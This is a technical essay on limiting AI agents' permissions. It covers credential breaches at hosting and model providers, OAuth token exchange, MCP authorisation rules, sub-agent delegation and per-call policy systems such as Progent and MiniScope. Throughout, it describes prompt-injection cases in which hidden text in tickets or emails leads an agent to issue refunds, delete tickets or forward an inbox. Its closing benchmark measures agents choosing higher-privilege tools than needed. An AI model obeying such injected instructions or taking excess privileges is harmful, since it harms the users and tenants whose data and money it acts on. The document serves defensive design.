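A narrow identity limits a service's access only if the systems that receive its credentials enforce those limits. Railway, a platform that builds and runs customers' software, used to build several customers' programs on the same virtual machine, with barriers between them. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) explains that on 20 October an attacker used a previously unknown flaw to read files outside their own build, including a credential that belonged to the build servers. Railway had intended this credential for build work only, but the software that scheduled the builds treated its holder as a trusted client, so the attacker could read records of other customers' builds.

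Railway's build records contained GitHub tokens that could each read just one repository. They also contained customers' own variables, which could include keys with no such limit. Railway revoked the build credential 10 hours after the first exploit. A one-hour token would have expired well before then, though the attacker might have been able to steal each replacement until Railway fixed the flaw.

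The attacker later found another way in and decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Before Railway knew the extent of the damage, Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, advised all users to replace every stored variable, including those whose keys were safe. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the stolen keys led to about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use.

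Read and McCarthy tracked two companies' keys stolen from one of the breached platforms. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. For the next few days, an automated check made only 14 to 120 calls a day on each key, apparently to confirm that it still worked. On the fourth day, someone used one of the keys to try models from many developers, and nearly all the models responded. The thieves then made roughly 800,000 calls to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, over about 30 hours, or about seven a second.

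A 24-hour credential would have expired well before the flood of calls, but not before the first test. Narrower permissions would also have helped, since this key worked with most of the catalogue and in AWS regions around the world. A rule that accepted the key only from the platform's own addresses would have blocked even the first test, which came from a residential address. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, recommends such limits for every key a company gives to a supplier.

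Address rules fail when the attacker works from inside the supplier's systems, as in the second breach at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. The attackers reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran their own workload there. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks has since replaced the affected credentials, removed excess permissions and tightened its network. Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its live model service, which doesn't keep them by default. But *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Notion also used Fireworks to classify how customers used AI, and the transcripts may have come from that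 work.

Two other customers traced their own incidents to Fireworks. As David recounts, Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and an attacker with Fireworks' valid credentials read driver's licence data there without setting off any alerts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket with records of its coding agent's work. Cursor had not removed the credentials in those records, and these credentials led to a tampered extension in its marketplace's cache. If Fireworks needed to read the records, a narrower key would not have protected the credentials in them, and Cursor would have had to remove them before giving Fireworks access.

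## Carrying each user's permissions through the agent

Even with a narrower role, the support assistant's ticket search can reach all one million tickets. Limiting the search further requires setting the assistant's permissions for each request, based on who is asking.

### Whose authority the agent uses

In the simplest design, the agent acts with its own authority. This works when no user is present, as with a nightly report. But then only the search tool's code keeps tenants' and workers' data apart. If that code has a bug, or lets the model choose the tenant, the tool becomes a confused deputy, using the agent's authority to return data the user isn't allowed to see.

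The agent could instead act with the user's full authority. The ticket store would then block it from opening any ticket the user isn't allowed to open, but the agent could also do everything else the user can. If the user is a support manager who can delete tickets, a hidden instruction in a ticket could lead the agent to delete them, even though its job never requires that.

The third design allows only what both the user and the agent may do, and narrows that further to the task:

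allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ the task's limits

The symbol ∩ means that an action has to appear on every list. Suppose a worker can read and edit 40 tickets, and the agent can read any ticket and issue refunds. The agent can read those 40 tickets for the worker. It cannot edit them, because it lacks edit permission, and it cannot issue refunds, because the worker lacks refund permission. If the task is to summarise one ticket, the third list limits the agent to reading that ticket.

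The task's limits are the hardest of the three to write down. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a request such as "triage these tickets" expresses a goal, which software can't check a tool call against. If a model turns the goal into limits, hostile text may influence those limits. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that limits on the resources an agent may use are easier to set than limits on everything it might do. It also allows for conditions, such as restricting the agent to the EU region. The software company could write such limits by hand for common tasks and rely on the first two lists for the rest.

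Even without task limits, the choice of credential makes a large difference to the ticket search.

| Credential the search tool presents | Tickets within reach |
|---|---|
| Shared service account | 1,000,000 |
| Token bound to one tenant | 1,000,000 ÷ 200 = 5,000 |
| Token bound to one user | 40 |

The tenant-bound token keeps customers' data apart, and the user-bound token also prevents the worker from accessing colleagues' tickets. But a hidden instruction in one ticket could still get the model to fetch the worker's other 39 tickets.

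An attacker who takes over the search tool itself could reach more tickets, because every active worker's token passes through it. If 300 workers used the assistant in an hour, and each could see 40 tickets that none of the others could, the attacker could collect 300 × 40 = 12,000 tickets. The company also has to remove the tool's old account from the ticket store, because the attacker could otherwise use it to get all one million tickets.

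### Consent and token exchange

A user-bound token usually starts with the user's consent. For the support assistant, the full path could look like this:

1. The assistant sends the worker's browser to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The request names the assistant, the scopes it wants and the search tool it wants to call.
2. The worker logs in and approves.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the assistant with a temporary code.
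4. The assistant trades the code for an access token. It also has to produce a secret that it created before step 1, so an intercepted code is useless on its own.
5. The assistant calls the search tool with the token.
6. The search tool sends that token to the authorisation server, proves its own identity and asks for a new token for the ticket store.
7. The authorisation server checks the request and issues the new token, which the search tool presents to the store.

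Steps 6 and 7 follow RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. The program making the exchange must submit a "subject token", which represents the user, and may add an "actor token", which represents the program that will act for the user. In the standard's main example, the new token issued in return lasts one minute.

If a token request includes only a subject token, the result can only be impersonation. The new token names only the worker, so the ticket store can't distinguish the agent's requests from the worker's. With delegation, the new token names the worker as its subject and the agent in a separate "act" field. Impersonation need not give the agent the worker's full authority, because either kind of token can have a narrow scope and a short life.

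*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, because nobody can hold an agent to account if its actions look the same as the user's. However, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, argues that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the acting agent across token types or to record what kind of actor it is.

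The authorisation server should check which program is asking for an exchange, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others. The user's token can also carry a "may_act" field that names the program allowed to act for that user, and the server can refuse any other program. The standard doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so if the company cancels the worker's original token, the ticket store may go on accepting the new one until it expires. This is a good reason for the one-minute lifetime.

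### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agent applications, which act as MCP clients, to programs that offer tools, called MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the latest revision, dated 28 July, makes authorisation optional. It directs servers that run locally and communicate through standard input and output to take credentials from their environment instead. A buyer therefore can't assume that a tool with MCP support respects each user's permissions.

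When a remote server does use authorisation, each token must work with only one recipient. The client must name the MCP server it wants to call when it asks for consent and again when it collects the token. The MCP server must reject any token not issued for it. If the server needs to call another system, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token and forbids the server to pass on the one it received.

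The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. If the ticket store accepted the search tool's tokens, a client could send its token directly to the store and bypass any limits or checks in the search tool. The store's log might also show the wrong caller, and someone who stole a token from one service could use it at the other.

The ban still leaves a gap because the rules require a separate token for the next system but don't require that token to identify the user. An MCP server could check every incoming token correctly, then query the ticket store under a service account that can read all one million tickets. South noted in 2025 that MCP did not fully standardise this second step and that developers often built their own solutions. The software company therefore has to specify the token exchange itself and make the store check the resulting token.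 A scope such as "read tickets" doesn't list the worker's 40 tickets, so the store has to look them up.

Scopes can also be too broad. Under MCP, clients should request only the scopes they need, and servers should list those scopes when they reject a request that has no token. If the server doesn't list them, the client should request every scope the server has published. So if a developer publishes all of the server's scopes but leaves the needed ones out of the rejection, clients that follow the rules will send the server broad tokens.

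MCP has no sessions of its own, so a server that needs to keep data between requests issues a reference, such as a shopping-cart number. If the server accepts the reference alone, anyone who guesses it can open another user's cart. The server should store the data under the user's identity from the verified token and reject the reference if anyone else sends it.

An attacker can bypass a user's consent when an MCP server connects many clients to one outside service. Suppose the server uses the same client ID with the outside service for all of them, and the service stores a cookie in each user's browser after the first approval. An attacker can register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie for that client ID and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives an authorisation code that can be exchanged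 for access as that user. To prevent this, the MCP server has to keep its own list of the clients each user has approved and ask the user about any new one.

Most of these rules are older than the July revision. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to an existing system. One of them addresses attacks in which a malicious authorisation server gets a client to send it a code issued by a legitimate server. The client must now compare the issuer named in the response with the one it expected. But if the legitimate server doesn't include its name and hasn't advertised that it would, the client may proceed without the check. A later revision of the Model Context Protocol is expected to make the name mandatory.

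When employees must approve each tool server separately, the process is tedious and their security team can't set one policy for everyone. In June 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced a stable extension that moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees already log in to. The identity provider signs a short-lived statement confirming that this user may reach this tool server through this client (Model Context Protocol, *Identity assertion*). The client exchanges the statement for an access token, and the user never sees a consent screen. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic has added it to Claude, and servers from Asana, Atlassian, Figma and others support it.

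The company gets a single record of who received access, and employees are less likely to connect a personal account by mistake. However, an agent may start the day connected to every tool server an administrator has enabled for the employee's group, even if the day's tasks don't require them all.

### Handing work to a sub-agent

Agents can pass parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents, without passing on the limits that apply to the task. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent meant only to summarise invoices passes a hidden payment request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction. The payment system then accepts the sub-agent's valid credential.

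Token exchange does not prevent this by itself. It can record a chain of agents by nesting "act" fields, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain doesn't reduce the permissions at each step. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a program can even request and receive a token with wider scopes than an earlier agent in the chain held. The authorisation server can refuse, but the standard leaves that to the server's policy. Under the standard, the receiving system should also consider only the user and the current agent when it decides on access, and earlier agents are listed only for information.

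Several proposals would build the shrinking into the credential. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states the conditions for a grant from a parent agent to a child:

- permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent)
- scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent)
- budget(child) ≤ budget remaining(parent)
- expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. If the child needs more, it has to get a new grant from someone with the authority to give it.

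In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent that passes on authority signs the narrower token it creates. The system that receives the last token works back through the chain to the original grant. At every step, it checks that the signature is valid, that the token is narrower than its parent, and that nobody has revoked it. It repeats the whole check each time, even if the token was valid a minute ago.

This need not be slow. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a technical report on a system called cA2A, which took about 0.22 milliseconds per step in a test of 5,400 generated chains, so a chain of five steps would add roughly a millisecond. *Access Control for Agentic AI* also proves that authority cannot grow along such a chain, because a subset of a subset is still a subset. The proof depends on the receiving system being able to read and compare the actual permissions, which it can't do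 from a scope name alone. The software needs rules establishing, for example, that reading one customer's case is narrower than reading all support records, and each kind of business has to define those rules for itself.

Narrow tokens alone can't enforce a shared limit on money or other resources that run out. Suppose a worker may refund up to $200 and the assistant starts two refund agents, each with a limit of $150. Each token is narrower than the worker's authority, but together the agents could refund $300. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) shows that checking each token separately can't solve this, because two agents can hold the same valid permission when only one of them may use what is left. The system has to reserve each agent's portion in a shared record before the agent starts, which loses part of the benefit of letting agents issue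 tokens without contacting a central server.

### Naming the person in the audit log

An audit log has to let an investigator trace an action to the person whose authority the agent used. Only delegation gives the ticket store both the worker's name and the agent's, and each system still has to record them.

Surapani and colleagues count it as an audit failure if nobody can connect the final action to a human sponsor, a policy, a scope and a decision. Under their requirements, the log entry for one refund might contain the following.

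| What the log records | Example |
|---|---|
| Person and tenant | Worker 17 at tenant 42 |
| Agents involved | Support assistant, then refund agent |
| Original request | "Refund this shopper if the parcel was late" |
| Permission given | Refund up to $50 on one order, for ten minutes |
| Action | Refund of $45 on that order |
| Decision | Allowed, with the rule and its version |
| Material the model had read | The ticket and the delivery record |

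The last row matters because a name in the log doesn't prove that the person wanted the action. The log would show the worker's name whether the worker asked for the refund or a hidden instruction caused it. The investigator would need the original request and the ticket to tell which had happened.

The log should identify the token without containing a usable copy of it. The Model Context Protocol warns that an attacker who finds tokens in a server's logs can make requests that look legitimate.

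### Answers that several people will read

These checks concern the person who asks, but in a shared channel other people read the answer too. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells an example from South's white paper. A chief financial officer connects an agent to a Slack channel using the officer's own credentials. A junior analyst then asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent opens salary files that the officer is allowed to read and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel.

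South found no widely used protocol for agents that serve several people with different permissions. Running the agent with the analyst's permissions would fix this case. But if the officer asked the question, the agent could again use the salary files, and the analyst would see the answer.

Kolhe proposes that the service work out who will see the answer before it retrieves anything, and use only data that all of them may see:

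usable data = permissions of reader 1 ∩ permissions of reader 2 ∩ … ∩ permissions of reader n

The permission check has to happen before the model reads the data, because a model that has read a salary may reveal it in a paraphrase that a filter on the finished answer would miss.

Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells products of this kind. The incidents he cites only weakly support the proposal. Of the four serious vulnerabilities he lists from 2025, three could send data to an attacker's server, and the fourth could let an attacker impersonate a user. None involved a colleague reading an answer in a shared channel, and a rule based on the channel's members would not have counted the attacker's server as a reader. The salary example is a sound argument for the rule, but it is hypothetical.

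The rule's drawback is that the assistant must withhold some answers. Suppose three support workers share a channel and each may see 40 tickets. If the first two have 12 tickets in common but all three share only three, the assistant can use just those three to answer a question there, even though the person asking could open 40. Adding a reader can never increase the number, and if a contractor with no ticket access joins, it falls to zero. The assistant could offer to reply privately, but even the offer may reveal that a relevant document exists. The check also depends on accurate permission records, and it can't account for people who join the channel later and read earlier answers.

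Memory raises the same problem when an agent repeats in one conversation what it learned in another. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) attaches to each remembered fact a list of the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use the fact only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list. It can use a fact from a group chat with Alice and Bob in a private chat with Bob, but it can't use a fact from the private chat in the group. If the software can't determine who is present, it uses only public facts.

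Liu tested the rule in 79 synthetic scenarios, and no forbidden fact reached the text prepared for the model. As Liu acknowledges, the rule guarantees that result if the software applies it correctly, so the test checks the implementation and shows little about how well the system would resist real attackers. The guarantee also depends on the chat platform reporting the participants correctly.

Liu accepts that the agent will sometimes withhold too much. If Alice and Bob each told the agent the same thing in private, the agent still can't mention it when they are together, because the software would have to interpret what the facts mean to decide that both already know.

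*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) adds a way to share a fact deliberately, by granting access to one more named group. The software checks each group separately and never merges them. If the agent learned a fact in a private chat with Bob and its owner later allowed its use with Alice, the agent could mention it to either of them alone. To use the fact with both present, the agent would need another grant from the owner that named the two together.

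## Limiting what the agent's tools can do

A token bound to one support worker keeps the assistant away from other people's tickets, but it does little to limit refunds. If both the worker and the assistant are allowed to issue them, a hidden instruction in any of the worker's 40 tickets could lead to a refund of any size. Preventing this requires limits on the task itself that software can check.

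### Levels of restriction

Surapani and colleagues distinguish several levels at which a designer can limit a tool. For the support assistant, they might work like this.

| Level | What the check decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model can see | A request for a summary comes with the ticket search only |
| Individual calls | Whether the task needs this call now | No refund until the assistant has looked up the order |
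| Arguments | Which values the call may contain | Refunds of at most $50 |
| Returned data | How much of the result reaches the model | Order and delivery dates, without the card number |

A further level covers what a sub-agent may inherit, which the narrowing tokens described earlier can enforce.

Hiding the refund tool prevents every refund, so it only suits tasks that don't need one. Limiting the tool's arguments keeps the tool available and reduces the harm from each mistake. Limiting the data a tool returns protects against leaks, because a model can't reveal a card number it never received. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds this last limit into a design called AgentSandbox. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile, and a temporary agent carries out each task with only the data a filter passes to it. The system then discards the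 temporary agent, along with any hostile instructions it has picked up.

Developers often limit which tools an agent has but not how it uses them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, the software kits used to build agents. By default, the frameworks controlled which tools an agent had but did not authorise each call, so an agent with a refund tool could refund any amount. Only nine of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) had put access control on their agents' data and tools.

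### Where the check runs

A prompt instruction such as "never refund more than $50" is not a reliable limit, because the model also reads the ticket, which may contain text that leads it to ignore the instruction. Surapani and colleagues accept that training and prompting make models propose fewer bad tool calls, but they want separate software to decide which calls to allow.

The software that checks tool calls can run in several places. If it runs next to the agent loop, it can see the worker's request and the steps so far, but a program that reaches the tool by another route avoids the check. If it runs in the service behind the tool, the check is much harder to avoid, but the service often receives only a credential and a refund request, with no information about the task. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* also advises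 developers to authorise every call against a written policy before it runs.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of a medical agent, points out that a check on the user's own device is weaker because a logged-in user can alter the traffic after the check. The software company should therefore run its refund check on the refund tool's server.

### Progent's rules for each call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe software that sits between an agent and its tools and compares every call with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the calls that match. The check has four steps:

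1. Progent collects the rules for the tool in the call.
2. If a "forbid" rule matches, Progent blocks the call.
3. If no "forbid" rule matches but an "allow" rule does, the call goes through.
4. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

When a call is blocked, the agent normally gets an error message with the reason, so it can try another way to finish the task. These steps don't use a model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same decision.

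However, a model does write the rules. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The model first writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

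The hidden instruction could also affect the model that updates the policy, since it reads the same emails. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, an update takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update needs approval. For example, lowering a refund limit from $50 to $40 would go through, but raising it to $60 would need approval. Progent uses an SMT solver to make the comparison. This is a program that can work out whether a logical statement holds for every possible value without trying each one. Even an attacker with complete control of the updating model can't expand the agent's permissions without approval.

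The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts everything, which removes the guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent's update step to loosen the policy. The comparison will detect the change, but the approver still has to reject it.

### MiniScope's permission hierarchies

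*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already publish, so nobody has to write new rules. It uses each service's documentation to list the methods that each scope allows. Methods are individual operations, such as reading or deleting a message. If one scope allows everything that another does and more, MiniScope places it higher in a hierarchy. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. For example, Google Calendar's scope for reading events sounds broader than its scope for reading public events, but it allows fewer methods.

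When the agent submits a plan, a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in it. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse result. Suppose a task has to read a ticket and its attachment, and the ticket service offers these scopes:

| Scope | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| A | Read tickets, plus 3 others |
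| B | Read attachments, plus 3 different ones |
| C | Read tickets and attachments, plus 3 others |

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives A and B, with a total weight of 4 + 4 = 8. Scope C covers both calls with a weight of 5.

MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't yet have. The user can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and attaches them to a call only after checking the call, so the agent can't get approval for a harmless plan and then use the credentials for something else.

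These limits can't be finer than the service's own scopes. If a payment company has a single scope for issuing refunds, MiniScope can withhold it but can't cap a refund at $50. As *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out, a task may also have more than one smallest set of permissions, a possibility that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss. To read one ticket's status, an agent could have permission to read all of that ticket or only the status of every ticket. Neither permission contains the other, and a count of methods doesn't show which would do more harm if misused.

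### Hiding tools until the task needs them

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes which tools an agent has as it works. According to Surapani and colleagues, AgenTRIM reconstructs and verifies the agent's tool interface before the agent runs, and uses the result as the starting point for its limits. At each step, it filters the tools and checks calls against the current status of the task. The support assistant would then start with the ticket search and get the refund tool only when it reached the refund step. AgenTRIM's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks in which the tools return data containing hostile instructions.

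*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) sets out precise rules for a related method, causal gating. The developer records which facts each tool needs before it can run, which facts it produces, and how risky it is. For a risky tool, the developer also lists the facts that count as authorisation, such as a confirmed payment, and the software hides the tool until those facts are present. At each step, the software searches for the best chain of tools from the current state to the goal and shows the model only the next tools in that chain.

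The best chain is the one with the lowest score:

score = number of tools + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The score for a sequence of tools is the number of tools plus λ times their total risk, where the operator chooses λ and a lower score is better. If λ is 2, a shortcut that uses one high-risk tool scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so a chain of four low-risk tools, which scores 4, is better. If λ is 0.5, the shortcut scores 3 and is better than the chain. However, the software still hides the high-risk tool, so the agent may be unable to continue.

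The method depends on where the authorisation facts come from. Iyer and Babu allow only trusted steps, such as a confirmation by the user or a system check, to create them, and found that the defence failed when hostile text could forge them. Even the trusted steps can be weak. In their test, reading an email confirmed the recipient of a reply, based on verified details about the message. A shopper who hides an instruction in a ticket is also its verified author, so a similar rule would let the support assistant reply to the attacker.

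### Attack rates and completed tasks

The published tests measure different things, which makes the systems hard to rank.

| System | Source of the policy | Test set | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, plus a fixed rule allowing harmless read-only tools | AgentDojo | 39.9%, then 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | A model | ASB, with ten scenarios | 70.3%, then 3.9% | About the same |
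| Causal gating | The developer's description of each tool | 182 tasks, 80 of them also under attack | 100%, then 0% | 100% in both cases |
| MiniScope | The services' scopes and the user's approval | Synthetic requests for ten real applications | No figure | No figure |

In Progent's main tests, the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore shows that the model wrote good policies, but these tests didn't check the guarantee against unapproved expansion. Most of the reduction came from the model's first policy, which cut the success rate to 2.5% without any updates. Only 6% of updates needed approval. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded, though the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Attacks written to fool the policy updater raised the success rate only slightly.

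Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for the agent in these tests. Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, followed 6.8% of attacks without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent reduced the rate by a similar proportion for both models, but a company using a newer model should expect a much smaller absolute reduction than GPT-4o's drop from 39.9%.

The result for causal gating follows almost directly from its design, because an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. Iyer and Babu's main test used a simple program that obeyed every hidden instruction if the tool was visible. When the software chose tools only by whether they helped to reach the goal, 25% of attacks still succeeded. Adding the authorisation check reduced this to 0%, and seven language models gave the same results. The check increased the text the models processed by about 17%. A bad setting did more harm. With λ at 0.5, the test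 program completed only 89% of tasks and failed half of those that needed a risky tool.

Zhu and colleagues measured excess permissions, delay and how often users had to confirm something, but they did not measure attacks. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. MiniScope also revealed excess permissions in real products. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector only offered features for reading email, but it requested scopes that covered 50 methods, including ones for changing and deleting email, when 32 would have been enough.

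### Hand-written and generated policies

Written rules work well for a tool with a few predictable uses. On ASB, Shi and colleagues replaced the model's policies with their own rules and cut successful attacks from 3.9% to zero. Most of the attacks that had succeeded involved tools with names and descriptions close to those of the tools the task needed, and the researchers had the advantage of knowing which tools to trust. Somebody also has to maintain such rules, and nobody can write them in advance for every request a general assistant might get.

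Other systems have a model write the policy for each request. According to Shi and colleagues, Conseca does this without a deterministic check on the policy. PAuth derives a narrow set of permissions from "slices" of the request's wording. AuthBench tests the skill behind these systems by asking models to produce the smallest set of permissions for a task, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026).

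Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test with five models from 2025 or earlier. They gave each model a finished plan and a list of scopes, then compared the scopes it chose with the solver's. The commercial models found the best answer 70–83% of the time and the open models 20–34%. Some wrong answers left out a permission the plan needed, and others allowed too much. For tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed an average of 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, and Qwen 3's allowed 2.19 times as many. Newer models may do better, but writing a policy from a request is harder than this test, in which the plan already listed the calls.

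A generated policy is also only as trustworthy as the request behind it. Progent's design assumes that the user's request is harmless, but Zhu and colleagues point out that users may paste in text from elsewhere. A support worker might write "please sort this out" above a shopper's message claiming that the company has approved refunds on all linked orders. If the model treats that claim as true, the first policy will allow refunds on any order. Every later check will then work correctly and still let the attacker's calls through. Progent's comparison would find no expansion, because the broad permission was there from the start. Surapani and colleagues see the same danger in PAuth, where a manipulated prompt may ask for a broader slice than the user intended.

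A fixed ceiling limits the damage:

allowed calls = hand-written ceiling ∩ generated policy

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes this kind of arrangement, with a ceiling for each role, narrower permissions for each task, and a ban on certain combinations. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose ceiling is a prediction that the software fixes before the agent reads any project files or tool results. Hostile text in those files can't raise the ceiling, but hostile text in the original request might.

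Progent's fixed "generic" rules can limit what any task's policy allows if they are written as prohibitions. Progent applies them first, and if a generic rule allows a call, the task's own policy can't block it. A generic rule that allowed refunds of up to $50 would permit them even when the worker had asked only for a summary. The software company should instead write a generic rule that forbids refunds over $50, and use the task's policy to control whether any refund is allowed.

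### A refund policy

Suppose one tenant's refund tool has this hand-written policy:

- The order must belong to the customer who wrote the ticket.
- A refund can be at most $50.
- Each ticket can have only one refund.
- The assistant can issue at most 20 refunds a day.

The check can read the amount from the call. For the other rules, it has to look up the order's owner, the ticket's author and the earlier refunds in the company's own records. It can't rely on the model for these facts, because a hidden instruction could make the model name the wrong customer. Progent's published rule language compares arguments with fixed values, so the company would have to add code for the lookups. As with a budget shared between agents, the code also has to reserve a place in the daily count before it pays the refund.

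The tenant has already issued six refunds today when the assistant makes four more calls. None of the tickets has had a refund before.

| Ticket | What is behind the call | Order belongs to the ticket's customer | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | A parcel arrived two weeks late | Yes | $45 | Allowed, seventh refund today |
| 302 | Hidden text tells the model to refund $400 | Yes | $400 | Denied, over $50 |
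| 303 | Hidden text gives the number of a stranger's order | No | $30 | Denied, wrong customer |
| 304 | A shopper falsely claims that a parcel never came | Yes | $48 | Allowed, eighth refund today |

Without the policy, the three dishonest calls would have cost the tenant $400 + $30 + $48 = $478. With it, they cost $48, or 90% less. The policy looks less effective when judged by the usual measure, the attack success rate, because one attack in three still succeeds. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* criticises this measure because a badly drafted message and the deletion of a company's files can both count as successful attacks.

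The caps also limit a tenant's loss to 20 refunds × $50 = $1,000 a day, even if the model obeys every hidden instruction it reads. If nobody noticed for 30 days, the loss could reach $30,000. An attack on all 200 tenants could cost $200,000 a day, so the software company might add a cap for the whole service. Lower caps would reduce these losses but would also affect honest shoppers, because once fraudsters have used up the day's refunds, a person has to deal with every genuine claim that follows.

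### Why the fraudulent refund passes

The calls for tickets 301 and 304 satisfy the policy in the same way. A rule based only on the order's owner, the amount and earlier refunds must allow both or deny both, and denying both would make the refund tool useless. The calls differ in whether the shopper's complaint is true, but the check has no access to that information.

The company could require a delivery record showing that the parcel was late or missing. If the record was accurate, this rule would stop the fraud on ticket 304, but it would also deny a refund to an honest shopper whose courier left the parcel at the wrong house and marked it as delivered. The company would need a different rule to catch a shopper who lied about a broken cup. As long as the assistant has to act on things that only the shopper knows, some false claims will satisfy every rule. A convincing lie has the same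 result as a hidden instruction to approve the refund, because the model makes the same tool call in both cases.

The designers of these systems acknowledge this limit. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They also removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, so Progent's 1.0% does not cover this kind of manipulation. MiniScope can't stop an attack that changes a call's arguments within an approved scope, and causal gating doesn't prevent misuse of a risky tool once the agent has authorisation. *Why Trust Your Agent?* tested a more restricted workflow for writing medical reports. It made two kinds of attack less successful with every model tested, but attackers could still manipulate diagnoses through the data fields just as easily.

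Information-flow designs such as CaMeL address part of this gap by controlling what untrusted text can influence. The agent writes a program for the task, and ordinary security analysis can then trace how data moves through it, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain. CaMeL takes the program's structure from the user's trusted request, so text that the agent reads later can't add steps. If a worker asked only for a summary of ticket 302, the program would have no refund step, whatever the ticket contained. The same approach can stop a customer's address from reaching an outside email, even if the assistant may read addresses and send emails. But when a worker asks the assistant to refund a shopper if the complaint is justified, the shopper's version of events has to influence the decision, and the refund on ticket 304 could still go through. The design also needs tools with clear meanings,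 such as "refund an order", and an agent that works by clicking on a screen doesn't have them. Shi and colleagues add that developers must change the agent's internal structure to use CaMeL, and that it affects how many tasks the agent completes.

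## Deciding when an agent gets more permission

A policy such as the refund rules limits what an agent may do. The agent can often choose among several permitted tools, some of which are far more powerful than the task requires. When a task needs something the policy forbids, a person or a program has to decide whether to make an exception.

### Choosing among tools that would all work

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests which tools agents pick when they have a choice. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three standard and three with higher privileges, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a validation step. Any of the six can finish the task alone, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege tool. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each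 tool was sufficient.

The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a maintenance outage, but a second call works. The higher-privilege tools work every time. The agent has five turns. A run counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all three standard ones.

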